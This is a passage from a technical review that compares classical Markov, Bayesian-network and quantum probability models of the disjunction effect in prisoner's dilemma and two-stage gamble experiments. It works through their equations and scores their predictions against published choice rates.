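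The proof also assumes that information changes only people's beliefs, not their initial intentions. Suppose that informed people begin with an even chance of intending to defect, but uninformed people begin with a 20% chance. At t = 0.2, the example then gives defection rates of 69% and 54% in the known conditions and 47% in the unknown condition. An ordinary Markov model can therefore produce a disjunction effect, though the effect fades if people deliberate for long enough. Broekaert and colleagues mention that random error in turning an intention into a response could also produce the effect. The error would have to be larger in the unknown condition, since equal error in all three conditions would preserve the average.

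The models that fail are therefore a class of Markov models which assume that people start from matching intentions and follow much the same process whether or not they know the other player's move. This assumption is a natural simplification, but probability theory does not require it.

### Dynamics that depend on uncertainty

Xin, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect*, dropped the assumption that everyone follows the same process. They noticed that people in the older model can forget what they were told. If cognitive dissonance acts alone on someone who has learned that the other player defected, about half the probability eventually moves to states in which the person believes that the other player cooperated.

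In their model, informed people can move only between the two states that match what they know. Uninformed people can move among all four. Two processes drive these moves. The first is payoff evaluation, in which the rate of moving from state j to state i is

x_i^λ / (x_i^λ + x_j^λ)

where x_i and x_j are the payoffs in the two states and λ measures how well people discriminate between payoffs. The second is cognitive dissonance, which moves people at a rate d from states in which belief and action disagree to states in which they agree.

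The balance between these processes depends on the person's uncertainty, which the researchers measure with Shannon entropy:

E = −Σ φ_i log₂ φ_i

Entropy is 0 when one state is certain, 1 when two states are equally likely and 2 when four are. An informed person therefore starts at 1 and an uninformed person at 2. The weight on cognitive dissonance is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−2.5E)) − 1

and payoff evaluation gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. At the start, payoff evaluation has a weight of about 15% for informed people but only 1% for uninformed ones. The researchers recalculate the weights after each small step in time and continue until the probabilities stop changing. The idea comes from dual-process theory, which holds that people rely more on intuition when a decision is complex and more on deliberation when it is simple.

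When fitted to Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the model gives defection rates of 95%, 85% and 63%, close to the observed rates of 97%, 84% and 63%. However, the researchers adjusted two quantities, λ and d, to match these three rates. They also chose the form of the weighting function and its constant of 2.5, which affect the predictions but do not count as adjustable quantities.

The payoff process also makes uninformed players drift towards believing that the other player will cooperate, simply because they would earn more points if that happened. In the original game, a player in state DD expects 30 points and a player in state CC expects 75. With λ = 1, the rate of moving from DD to CC is 75/105, or 0.71, and the rate of moving back is 0.29. This drift is closer to wishful thinking than to deliberation. We cannot tell from the close fit how much of the low defection rate comes from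 the drift and how much from the uncertainty weights.

The model rules out some results. Xin, Sun and colleagues tried every combination of 100 values for each adjustable quantity. The unknown rate was below both known rates in 53% of the combinations and between them in the other 47%, so it was never above both. The defection rate was also never higher after news of cooperation than after news of defection. In Hristova and Grinberg's games with awkward payoffs, the rate was 89% after news of cooperation and 88% after news of defection. This order is inconsistent with the model, but a one-point difference in so small a sample could easily be chance. A larger experiment with a clear reversal would be strong evidence against the model.

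### Bayesian networks with hidden variables

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect variables that depend directly on one another, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The simplest network for the prisoner's dilemma has one arrow, from the other player's move to the participant's. If the table for the participant's move contains the choice rates from the two known conditions, the network predicts that the rate in the unknown condition will be a weighted average of them, as the law of total probability does.

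In *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?*, Moreira and Wichert (2018) examined whether hidden variables could help classical networks. A hidden variable is something the experimenter doesn't observe, such as a player's type. According to Nasu and Maruyama, Moreira and Wichert found that classical networks with hidden variables can match the observed rates, but only with increasingly complex hidden structure, and that no single simple network fit both the known and unknown conditions.

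Adding a hidden variable H does not by itself let a classical model predict a defection rate outside the range between the two rates observed when the other player's move is known. Suppose H is the player's type, and each type has its own defection rate after each move by the other player. Averaging over the types gives one overall defection rate for each move, and the rate when the move is unknown is a weighted average of those two. The hidden variable can change this prediction only if its distribution, or its effect on choice, changes when the experimenter withholds the other player's move.

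For example, suppose that people either work through the possible moves or choose on impulse. Everyone who knows the other player's move works through the game and defects at the original rates of 97% and 84%. When the move is unknown, half of people work through the game and defect at the average rate of 90.5%, while the other half choose on impulse and defect 35% of the time. The overall defection rate when the move is unknown is then about 63%, as observed. A single network can represent this if it includes a variable for whether the experimenter revealed the move, with an arrow from that variable to the person's way of choosing.

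The example is close to Tversky and Shafir's view that people are reluctant to think through uncertain outcomes, but no independent evidence supports its two new numbers. If 60% of uninformed people worked through the game, a defection rate of about 22% among the rest would fit equally well. An experimenter would need a separate measure of how people choose, such as response times or written reasons, to tell these versions apart.

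### Graded expectations

Nasu and Maruyama need no hidden player types and no description of how a decision unfolds. They drop the conventional model's assumption that every uninformed person is certain of the other player's move. Instead, their model gives each person a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expect defection, and divides this scale into intervals. The defection rate is

P(defect) = Σ (share of people in interval k) × (defection rate in interval k)

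This is the law of total probability with more than two groups. People in the lowest interval are sure the other player will cooperate, so they defect at the known rate for players told that the other cooperated. Likewise, people in the highest interval defect at the known rate for players told that the other defected. If everyone belongs to one of these two intervals, the result is the conventional model.

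The model can assign any defection rate to people who are unsure what the other player will do, because no experiment with known and unknown conditions has measured that rate. If these people defect less often than both those who are sure the other player will defect and those who are sure the other player will cooperate, the defection rate in the unknown condition can fall below the rates in both known conditions without violating classical probability.

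### How the model can match any three rates

Nasu and Maruyama's proof uses only three intervals. Let d_U be the unknown rate, and let d_D and d_C be the rates after news of defection and cooperation. All three must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof puts a small share t of people in each outer interval and the remaining 1 − 2t in the middle. If q is the defection rate in the middle, the model matches the data when

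d_U = t × d_C + (1 − 2t) × q + t × d_D

Solving for q gives

q = [d_U − t(d_C + d_D)] / (1 − 2t)

Finally, q must be a possible rate, which it is whenever t is smaller than ½, d_U/2 and (1 − d_U)/2. Since d_C and d_D add up to less than 2, the numerator of q is greater than d_U − 2t, which is positive because t is below d_U/2. The numerator is also less than d_U, which is below 1 − 2t because t is less than (1 − d_U)/2. So q lies between 0 and 1.

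For the original prisoner's dilemma, the rates are 63%, 97% and 84%, so t must be below 0.185. Taking t = 0.1 gives

q = [0.63 − 0.1 × (0.84 + 0.97)] / 0.8 = 0.449 / 0.8 ≈ 0.56

In this version (t = 0.10), 10% of uninformed people are sure of cooperation and defect 84% of the time, 10% are sure of defection and defect 97% of the time, and the other 80% defect 56% of the time, for an overall defection rate of 63%. The fit is just as good if t = 0.05 and the remaining people defect 60% of the time, or if t = 0.15 and they defect 51% of the time. We cannot tell from the three observed rates which version is right.

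A second theorem states that the model can reproduce any three rates that the standard quantum model produces, if all three are strictly between 0 and 1. This follows immediately from the first theorem, which covers any three rates in that range. The result counters the claim that these data require quantum probability, but it would apply equally to three such rates chosen at random.

### What the flexibility costs

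The three-interval model uses five adjustable quantities (two shares and three defection rates) to describe three observations. It would also have fitted results that nobody has found. For example, if the unknown rate in 1992 had been 10% instead of 63%, the model could have fitted it by putting 4% of people in each outer interval and giving the middle group a defection rate of 3%. Nasu and Maruyama use the theorem to show that classical probability permits the disjunction effect. One working version of the model is enough to show this, but not to explain or predict the effect.

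The model also attributes uninformed people's lower defection rate to mixed expectations without explaining why mixed expectations would make people defect less. A player who cares only about payoffs should be no more tempted to cooperate when unsure than when certain. In the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, a player who expects the other to defect with probability p gains an average of 10 − 5p by defecting rather than cooperating. This gain is always between 5, its value when the other player is certain to defect, and 10, its value when the other player is certain to cooperate.

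One way to make the model predictive is to estimate its quantities in one experiment and keep them for the next. The values that fit the original data exactly are 10% in each outer interval and a middle rate of 56%. With these values and the known rates from the 2006 experiment (91% and 84%), the model predicts an unknown rate of 62%, close to the observed 66%. With the known rates from Hristova and Grinberg's 2008 experiment (97% and 93%), it predicts 64%, which is 24 points below the observed 88%. The shares or the middle rate would therefore have to vary between experiments, and nothing in the model explains why they would.

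An experimenter could also test the middle group directly by telling participants that a computer opponent will defect with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with each participant randomly assigned one of these probabilities. This might work better than asking people what they expect, which could change their choices, as it did in Croson's experiment. If graded expectations explain the disjunction effect, defection should be lowest somewhere in the middle of this range. If the defection rate rises or falls steadily across the range, mixed expectations alone cannot explain the effect.

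## Making predictions with quantum probability models

Quantum models of choice use the mathematics that physicists apply to atoms and light, but they need not assume that the brain is a quantum system. Pothos and Busemeyer set that question aside and ask only whether the mathematics describes behaviour well. Yukalov and Sornette write in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* that they could even avoid the word "quantum", since they use none of the physics. Quantum models differ from classical ones mainly in how they calculate the probability of an event, as *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* explains.

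### Amplitudes and interference

In ordinary probability, a person who doesn't know the result of the first bet can accept the second in two ways. They can believe they won and accept, or believe they lost and accept. If the two beliefs are equally likely, and people accept at the original rates of 69% after a win and 59% after a loss, the two ways have probabilities of 0.345 and 0.295, for a total of 0.64.

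A quantum model gives each route an amplitude instead. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The square of its length is a probability, so the arrows for these two routes have lengths of √0.345 = 0.587 and √0.295 = 0.543. The model joins the arrows end to end and then squares the distance from start to finish. If the arrows are at right angles, the result is 0.345 + 0.295 = 0.64, the classical answer. If they point in opposite directions, they nearly cancel, and the result is 0.002. In general,

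P = p₁ + p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) × cos θ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two routes and θ is the phase, the angle between the arrows. The last term is the interference term. To match the observed acceptance rate of 36%, it must equal −0.28. This requires cos θ = −0.28/0.638 = −0.44, or a phase of about 116°.

The formula can give invalid probabilities. If both arrows pointed the same way, the result would be 1.28. The probabilities of accepting and refusing must also add up to 1, and using the same phase for both actions does not ensure this. The two routes to refusing have probabilities of 0.155 and 0.205, which add up to 0.36. The observed refusal rate is 0.64, and matching it requires a phase of about 38°. Every quantum model therefore needs some way to keep the total at 1.

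### The four-part state

Pothos and Busemeyer keep the total probability at 1 by following the rules of quantum theory closely. The simplest quantum model would treat a player's belief and action as two descriptions of the same two-part state. The defection rates in the two known conditions would then have to add up to 100%, but in the original prisoner's dilemma they add up to 181%. Pothos and Busemeyer therefore use the same four states as in their Markov model (DD, DC, CD and CC, with the belief first and the intended action second).

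An uninformed player starts with an amplitude of ½ for each state, and squaring gives each a probability of ¼. Learning that the other player defected leaves amplitudes of 1/√2 for DD and DC and zero for the others. Learning that the other player cooperated does the same for CD and CC. The uninformed state is a superposition of these two, meaning a sum of their amplitudes:

(½, ½, ½, ½) = (1/√2) × [(1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1/√2, 1/√2)]

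Pothos and Busemeyer interpret a superposition in the quantum model to mean that a person is not committed to any state until they choose. In a Markov model, the person is always in exactly one state, even if nobody else knows which.

### The Hamiltonian

The state then changes according to Schrödinger's equation,

dψ/dt = −iHψ, which gives ψ(t) = e^(−itH) ψ(0)

where ψ is the list of four amplitudes, i is the square root of −1, and H is a matrix called the Hamiltonian. It plays the role of the rate matrix in the Markov model. When its entries are real numbers, it must be symmetric, and this keeps the four probabilities adding up to 1. For the prisoner's dilemma, the matrix is

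| | DD | DC | CD | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DD** | a − g | b | −g | 0 |
| **DC** | b | g − a | 0 | −g |
| **CD** | −g | 0 | a + g | b |
| **CC** | 0 | −g | b | −a − g |

with a = μ/√(1 + μ²), b = 1/√(1 + μ²) and g = γ/√2. The model has two adjustable quantities, μ and γ.

The terms with a and b are the payoff part. They connect states that share a belief, so they change what a player intends to do but not what the player believes. Like the switching rate k in the Markov model, μ increases with the payoff advantage of defecting and is the same for both beliefs in Pothos and Busemeyer's sample game. With the payoff part alone, the probability of defecting in a known condition is

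P(defect) = ½ + [μ/(1 + μ²)] × sin² t

When μ is 0.51, this probability rises from 50% at the start to 90% at t = π/2, then falls back to 50% at t = π.

The payoff part cannot produce a disjunction effect by itself. A player who starts out believing that the other will defect can only reach DD or DC, and one who starts out believing that the other will cooperate can only reach CD or CC. Amplitudes interfere only when they arrive at the same state, and the two beliefs lead to different states. The defection rate when the other's move is unknown is therefore the average of the rates when it is known, as in the Markov model.

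The terms with g are the belief-alignment part, the counterpart of the cognitive dissonance matrix in the Markov model. They connect states that share an intended action and change the belief to match it. If this part acts alone with γ = 1, an uninformed player at t = π/2 has a probability of ½ each for DD and CC. In the gamble, the same terms move people who intend to play towards believing they won, and people who intend to refuse towards believing they lost. Combining the two parts lets both starting beliefs lead to the same final state, which makes interference possible.

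### Choosing the time

A Markov model's predictions reach a steady state if people deliberate for long enough, but the quantum model's predictions keep oscillating, so they depend on when people decide. Pothos and Busemeyer set the decision time at t = π/2, when the payoff part first peaks, and suggest that this corresponds to about two seconds. They argue that people probably decide as soon as one option looks better, because the tasks are simple and participants have a reason to answer quickly. In their calculations, interference appears only after about three quarters of the decision time has passed.

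People don't all decide at the same moment, but averaging the predictions over decision times from half to twice the standard value made little difference to the fit. Looking for the oscillation would be a more distinctive test. If people could be made to deliberate for longer, the quantum model predicts that their tendency to defect would fall and then rise again, which the simple Markov model does not predict.

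### Fitted and observed rates

The table compares the observed rates with the best-fitting ones. The prisoner's dilemma rates are averages of four experiments. In the first known condition, participants were told that they had won the gamble or, in the prisoner's dilemma, that the other player had defected.

| | First known condition | Second known condition | Unknown condition |
|---|---|---|---|
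| **Gamble, observed** | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| **Gamble, model** (μ = 0.59, γ = 1.74) | 68% | 58% | 37% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, observed** | 84% | 66% | 55% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, model** (μ = 0.51, γ = 2.09) | 81% | 65% | 57% |
| **The same, with varied decision times** (μ = 0.47, γ = 2.10) | 77% | 64% | 58% |

The model fits closely, but with two parameters adjusted to fit three rates, it had little chance to fail. Without the belief-alignment part, μ = 0.51 would give a defection rate of 90% in all three conditions, so the model needs that part to produce any difference between them. The next table uses the values fitted to the prisoner's dilemma to show how belief alignment lowers the defection rate when the other player's choice is unknown. It gives the probability of each state in which the player defects.

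| Final state | Told of defection | Told of cooperation | Average of the two | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DD** | 45% | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| **CD** | 36% | 56% | 46% | 11% |
| **Defection rate** | 81% | 65% | 73% | 57% |

Interference makes DD more likely and CD much less likely. The final amplitude for CD is −0.24 − 0.55i for players told that their opponent defected and −0.19 + 0.72i for players told that their opponent cooperated. The uninformed player's amplitude is the sum of these divided by √2. The imaginary parts have opposite signs and largely cancel, leaving about −0.30 + 0.13i, and the squared magnitude of this amplitude gives a probability of 11%.

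Oddly, the table also gives a 36% probability that a player who has just learned that the other defected ends up in CD, believing that the other cooperated. Adding the 4% for CC brings the total probability of this false belief to about 39%, allowing for rounding. Xin, Sun and colleagues objected to this kind of forgetting in the older Markov model, and the quantum model has the same problem.

### A limit on the unknown rate

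The average rates for the prisoner's dilemma hide a more serious problem. In this model, the uninformed state is an equal superposition of the two informed states and goes through the same process. The joined arrows can never be longer than the two lengths added together. If c_D and c_C are the cooperation rates after news of defection and of cooperation, the cooperation rate in the unknown condition can therefore be at most

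½ × (√c_D + √c_C)²

For the average rates, c_D is 16% and c_C is 34%, so the limit on cooperation is 48%. The model can therefore predict a defection rate as low as 52%, which allows for the observed 55%. But in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the cooperation rates were 3% and 16%, so the limit is 16%. The model then predicts at least 84% defection for any values of μ and γ, but the observed rate was 63%. In the 2006 experiment, the model predicts at least about 75% defection, but the observed rate was 66%.

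The model can match the average only because the average includes Croson's experiment, where the "known" rates are based on guesses. In the other three experiments in Pothos and Busemeyer's table, the known rates average 90% and 78% and the unknown rate averages 63%, but with those known rates the model cannot produce an unknown rate below 70%. For the gamble, the known rates let the model produce an acceptance rate as low as 28%, so it can match the observed 36%.

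A close fit would not show that choice requires quantum probability. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) gives a three-state Markov model that fits any data with a disjunction effect. The model is classical, but in it, settling the first question can change a person's state beyond ordinary belief updating.

### The phase problem

When modellers choose μ and γ, or the phase itself, to match an experiment's results, they describe that experiment after the fact. To predict the results of a new experiment, they need to know the phase in advance. Surov and colleagues call this the phase problem in *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition*, and propose that the phase in the two-stage gamble is roughly constant.

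They calculated the phase for ten published sets of results. They then dropped two in which participants considered all three questions together and two with different odds and payoffs. The remaining six phases ranged from 97° to 117°, with an average of 107° and a standard deviation of 7°. Next they ran a new experiment with 85 students in Saint Petersburg, of whom only 30% accepted after a win and 24% after a loss. With a phase of 107°, the predicted acceptance rate in the unknown condition is

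0.27 + √(0.30 × 0.24) × cos 107° = 0.19

and the observed rate was 17%.

This was a real prediction for a new group of people, but a much simpler rule would have given the same result. When the two known rates are close together, a phase of 107° amounts to multiplying their average by about 0.7, and 0.7 × 27% is also 19%. The agreement among the six phases is also less impressive than it looks. Surov and colleagues calculate that six random phases would all fall within 20° of each other less than once in 500,000 tries, but a 20° range can cover very different behaviour. At the known rates from 1992, phases from 97° to 117° correspond to unknown rates from 56% down to 35%.

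### A fixed shift of one quarter

Yukalov and Sornette fix the size of the interference term instead of the phase. They write the probability of an action as

p = f + q

where f is the classical weighted average and q is the interference term, which they also call the attraction factor. They interpret q as the effect of emotions and subconscious feelings. Since the probabilities of accepting and refusing add up to 1, and so do their classical values, the two interference terms must add up to zero. If uncertainty lowers acceptance by some amount, it raises refusal by the same amount. Yukalov and Sornette call this interference alternation.

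They infer the direction of the shift from people's dislike of uncertainty. They argue that uncertainty frightens people and that fear discourages action, comparing the effect to a rabbit freezing in front of a boa. Accepting the bet is an action, unlike refusing it, so q is negative for accepting.

For the size of the shift, they give two derivations. The first starts from the interference formula,

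|q| = 2 × |cos θ| × √[P(G | W) × P(W) × P(G | L) × P(L)]

with the letters used earlier for the gamble. With no other information, they assume that |cos θ| and each of the four probabilities could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and so replace each by its average of ½. The result is 2 × ½ × √(1/16) = ¼, which they call the quarter law.

But the average of a square root differs from the square root of the average. If the odds of the first bet are even and the other quantities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expression averages 2/9, or about 0.22. This is close to a quarter, but the derivation does not show that the value should be exactly a quarter.

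The second derivation assumes that |q| itself varies from person to person. The average would be 0 if everyone had a value of 0, and ½ if the values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Yukalov and Sornette mix these two cases equally, which gives an average of ¼. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) adds that several other distributions have the same average, and treats this as a sign that the law is general. However, other distributions have different averages, and the theory doesn't specify which distribution describes people.

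For the original gamble, the quarter law predicts an acceptance rate of 64% − 25% = 39% in the unknown condition, and the observed rate was 36%. It is also close for the holiday problem from the same 1992 paper, in which 54% of students would buy the holiday after passing the exam and 57% after failing it. The predicted rate when the result is unknown is 55.5% − 25% = 30.5%, and the observed rate was 32%. The law is less accurate for most later experiments on the gamble and the prisoner's dilemma.

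A fixed shift also predicts a negative rate, which is impossible, when the average of the known rates is below 25%. For the students in Saint Petersburg, whose average was 27%, the law predicts that only 2% would accept.

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither move is inaction, so a dislike of acting under uncertainty does not explain which way choices should shift. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead appeals to people's general tendency to cooperate and to find betrayal unattractive. So the predicted direction of the shift depends on a different psychological assumption in each game.

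With that assumption, the law predicts a defection rate of 90.5% − 25% = 65.5% for Shafir and Tversky's experiment, close to the observed 63%. But the interference formula behind the law does not allow such a large shift. Cooperation would have to rise by 0.25 to match the fall in defection. The two routes to cooperation have probabilities of 0.015 and 0.08, so the interference term can be at most 2√(0.015 × 0.08) ≈ 0.07. A rise of 0.25 would require a cosine of about 3.6, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The prediction therefore comes from subtracting 25 points from an average rather than from a calculation with amplitudes.

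### A network with a rule for the phase

Moreira and Wichert object that a fixed shift doesn't account for the differences between experiments. Their quantum-like Bayesian network calculates a separate phase for each experiment from its known rates. It has the same structure as the simplest classical network for the prisoner's dilemma, but it replaces each probability with an amplitude and the classical sum with the interference formula.

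For Shafir and Tversky's rates, with equal weights on the other player's moves, the values for the participant's two actions are

Defect: 0.485 + 0.420 + 2√(0.485 × 0.420) × cos θ = 0.905 + 0.903 × cos θ

Cooperate: 0.015 + 0.080 + 2√(0.015 × 0.080) × cos θ = 0.095 + 0.069 × cos θ

The same phase applies to both actions, so the two values do not generally add up to 1. The model therefore divides each by their total.

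The phase comes from a geometric comparison of the two actions. The model treats the route probabilities as two vectors, (0.485, 0.420) for defecting and (0.015, 0.080) for cooperating. Together with the line joining their end points, they form a triangle. Let C be the angle between the vectors, B the angle between the joining line and the vector for defecting, and A the angle between the joining line and the vector for cooperating. In radians (where π is 180°), A is 2.382, B is 0.087 and C is 0.672. The model then calculates

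r = (C − B)/A = (0.672 − 0.087)/2.382 = 0.245

and uses r to choose one of three formulas for the phase. Since r is above 0.2 here, the phase is π − C/2 = 2.8057, or about 161°. The cosine of this angle is −0.944, so the value for defecting is about 0.053 and the value for cooperating about 0.030. Dividing 0.053 by the total gives a predicted defection rate of 64%, against 63% observed.

The table shows what each of the three formulas would have predicted for the same experiment.

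| Value of r | Phase | Defect | Cooperate | Predicted defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0** | π = 3.1416 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 8% |
| **From 0 to 0.2** | π − C = 2.4698 | 0.198 | 0.041 | 83% |
| **Above 0.2** | π − C/2 = 2.8057 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 64% |

Moving the phase from 161° to 180° lowers the predicted rate from 64% to 8%. The prediction's accuracy therefore comes from the rule that sets the phase, not from the use of amplitudes. The rule has little theory behind it. Moreira and Wichert wanted a phase near π because violations of the sure-thing principle involve a lower choice rate, and they chose the thresholds of 0 and 0.2 after examining published results from the two games. If they had chosen 0.25 instead of 0.2, they would have predicted 83% for Shafir and Tversky's experiment.

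Supporters of the model reply that once the rule is chosen, the model has no free parameters, unlike a model fitted separately to each experiment. This is true for experiments that played no part in choosing the rule, but for those that did, a good match shows only that the rule summarises their results.

Dividing by the total makes the predictions very sensitive to the phase. In the example, the two values add up to only 0.082, so dividing by it makes each about 12 times larger, along with any error. In one of Li and Taplin's games, the phase was only 0.03 radians (less than 2°) from the value that would have matched the data, but the predicted defection rate was 70% and the observed rate was 63%. Moreira and Wichert compare this sensitivity to deterministic chaos and take it as a sign of how hard human decisions are to predict. A simpler explanation is that it comes from dividing by a number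 close to zero.

With other known rates, the phase hardly matters. For Croson's averages of 67% and 32%, every phase gives a defection rate between 49% and 51%, well above the 30% observed among people who made no guess. The network can therefore predict almost any rate for one experiment but only rates near 50% for another, and nothing about how people decide explains this difference.

### The balanced network

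Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020), in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, revised the 2016 network because of these problems. They point out that dividing the interference terms by a total has no clear interpretation and makes the predictions too sensitive to the phase. Their law of balance requires the interference terms for the two actions to be equal in size and opposite in sign. The values then add up to 1 without division. This is the same condition as Yukalov and Sornette's interference alternation, but the balanced network also keeps each term within its size limits.

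For Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the term for cooperating can be at most 0.069 in size, so the term for defecting can be no larger, even though its own formula would allow 0.903. The defection rate must therefore be within 0.069 of the classical value of 0.905, or between 0.84 and 0.97. The observed rate of 0.63 is far below this range, so no phase can produce it. The same lower limit applied to Pothos and Busemeyer's model.

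Unequal weights on the other player's two moves would not help much. Whatever the weights, the cooperation rate in the unknown condition cannot exceed the sum of the two known cooperation rates, 3% + 16% = 19%, so defection cannot fall below 81%. This is also the lower limit in Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's test for group rates. A model with two interfering routes and probabilities that add up to 1 without rescaling can therefore never produce group rates that would prove a violation of the sure-thing principle. The 2016 network could match the original prisoner's dilemma results only because it rescaled its values.

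The balanced network still needs a rule for choosing one number within the permitted range. Wichert and colleagues use what they call the law of maximum uncertainty. The first of its two parts applies when the ranges for the two actions do not overlap. The model then predicts the value in each range closest to 50%, where uncertainty about the choice is greatest. For Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the range is 84% to 97% for defecting and 3% to 16% for cooperating, so the model predicts a defection rate of 84%.

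In the original gamble, the ranges do overlap. The acceptance rate can be anywhere from 28% to almost 100%, so the value closest to 50% is 50% itself. Wichert and colleagues argue that predicting 50% would lose the information in the known rates. They instead use a "mirror principle", which sets the predicted acceptance rate equal to the largest possible interference term for refusing, 2√(0.155 × 0.205) = 0.36. This matches the observed 36%. When the two known rates are similar, this term is almost equal to the refusal rate given by the classical average, also 36% here, so the mirror principle in effect uses the classical refusal rate as the predicted acceptance rate.

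The model's prediction jumps suddenly when the law switches from one part to the other. Suppose the two known acceptance rates are equal. If both are just above 75%, the ranges do not overlap and the model predicts that slightly more than 50% will accept in the unknown condition. If both are just below 75%, the ranges overlap and the prediction drops to about 25%. An experimenter could test this by using payoffs that bring the known rates close to 75% on either side. There is no obvious psychological reason for acceptance to halve at that point.

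## Scoring predictions against published choice rates

Researchers can score a model against published experiments if it predicts a number for the unknown rate from the two known rates. Wichert and colleagues scored their own balanced network, the 2016 network and the quarter law against four results from the prisoner's dilemma and three from the gamble.

The table below gives their figures, along with predictions from two simple rules for comparison. The classical average gives the two known rates equal weight. The last column predicts each unknown rate as the mean of the unknown rates in the other experiments on the same task, without using the known rates. For example, the prediction for Shafir and Tversky's experiment is (72 + 66 + 88)/3 = 75.3%.

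| | People | Observed | Quarter law | 2016 network | Balanced network | Classical average | Mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma (defection)** | | | | | | | |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 80 | 63% | 65% | 64% | 84% | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 30 | 72% | 54% | 71% | 59% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 88 | 66% | 63% | 80% | 76% | 87.5% | 74.3% |
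| Hristova and Grinberg, 2008 | 20 | 88% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| **Mean absolute error (points)** | | | 10 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 16 | 10.5 |
| **Gamble (acceptance)** | | | | | | | |
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992 | 98 | 37% | 39% | 36% | 36% | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, 2001 | 135 | 48% | 35% | 40% | 39% | 59.5% | 39% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 57 | 41% | 29% | 41% | 45% | 54% | 42.5% |
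| **Mean absolute error (points)** | | | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 6 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |predicted rate − observed rate|

In the prisoner's dilemma, the 2016 network's predictions were off by 1, 1, 14 and 2 percentage points, an average of 4.5. Wichert and colleagues do not report such averages, but their paper gives the rates needed to calculate them.

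All three models beat the classical average in both tasks. This is easy to do, because the modellers already knew that choice rates in the unknown condition tend to fall below that average. The mean of the other results is a better baseline because it uses no theory. The quarter law does about as well as this baseline in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the gamble. The balanced network does slightly worse than the baseline in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly better in the gamble. Only the 2016 network clearly beats it in both tasks.

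*Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) reports that detailed comparisons with experiments confirm the quarter law. The two original experiments support this claim, since the law misses each result by only about 2 points. It misses the other five results by 3, 12, 13, 18 and 18 points.

### Fitting and predicting

A model fits a result if someone used that result to choose the model's quantities or rules, and predicts it otherwise. The difference matters because a flexible model can fit almost any result. Nasu and Maruyama's classical model, for example, would have an error of zero in every row of the table.

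*A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* reports an almost perfect match with the prisoner's dilemma. It uses the values Pothos and Busemeyer had already fitted to prisoner's dilemma results (μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09), so the match repeats their fit and adds no new evidence.

The 2016 network's score in the table is not a test on new data, because Moreira and Wichert took their thresholds from published results on these games. *QuLBIT* (2020), which describes software for such networks, states that the 2016 and 2020 rules find the phase "without manually fitting the data". This is true in the sense that nobody adjusted the phase separately for each experiment.

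Recalculating the network's predictions shows that its accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on those thresholds. The quantity r, which determines which of the three phase formulas applies, is below 0 for all three gamble results. It is between 0 and 0.2 for every prisoner's dilemma result in the table except Shafir and Tversky's, and for all seven games in Li and Taplin's average. The formula for r above 0.2 therefore applies only to Shafir and Tversky's original prisoner's dilemma experiment. Raising that threshold to 0.25 would change the prediction for this experiment to 83% and double the network's mean absolute error in the prisoner's dilemma to 9 points, close to the baseline's 10.5.

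Moreira and Wichert defend the rule by saying that it calculates the phase without using the result of the experiment being predicted. They also point out that Yukalov and Sornette studied published experiments before choosing a fixed shift, and they accept that any rule of thumb will sometimes fail.

Wichert and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2016 rule as learned specifically for disjunction effects. The results of their balanced network can more fairly be called predictions, because it uses no thresholds taken from the data. However, two of the three researchers had published the 2016 paper, so they knew most of these results when they devised the network.

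### Relative errors depend on which action is scored

Many papers in this literature report a fit error instead of an absolute error. Moreira and Wichert define it as

fit error = |1 − predicted rate / observed rate| × 100%

In the worked example, the network predicts a defection rate of 72.1% and the observed average is 64%, so the fit error is 12.6%. The same prediction implies a cooperation rate of 27.9%, against 36% observed, which gives a fit error of 22%. The prediction misses by 8.1 points in both cases, but the fit error is larger for cooperation because the miss is divided by a smaller observed rate.

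Scoring cooperation instead of defection can change which model appears better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the quarter law has an average fit error of about 14% for defection, compared with 17% for the balanced network. For cooperation, the quarter law's error is 57% and the balanced network's is 37%. Most of the reversal comes from Hristova and Grinberg's experiment, where only 12% of choices were cooperative. The quarter law predicts 30%, a fit error of 150%.

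The mean absolute error avoids this problem, since a prediction that is 8 points too high for one action is 8 points too low for the other. But it treats a miss of 5 points as equally serious near 50% and near 100%. Measures based on likelihood handle this better, though they require the number of choices as well as the rates.

### How accurate could a perfect model be?

Even a model that predicted the true choice rate exactly would miss the observed rate, because each experiment tests only a sample of people. If each person makes one choice, the average miss is about 0.8 standard errors.

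For the prisoner's dilemma experiments in the table, the standard errors are 5.4, 8.2, 5.1 and 7.3 points, so even a perfect model would have a mean absolute error of about 5 points. For the gamble, it would be about 4 points. The difference between errors of 3 and 5 points in the gamble is therefore no reason to prefer the 2016 network to the balanced one.

These figures are rough because participants in the prisoner's dilemma usually played several games, which makes the observed rates somewhat more precise than if each person had played only once.

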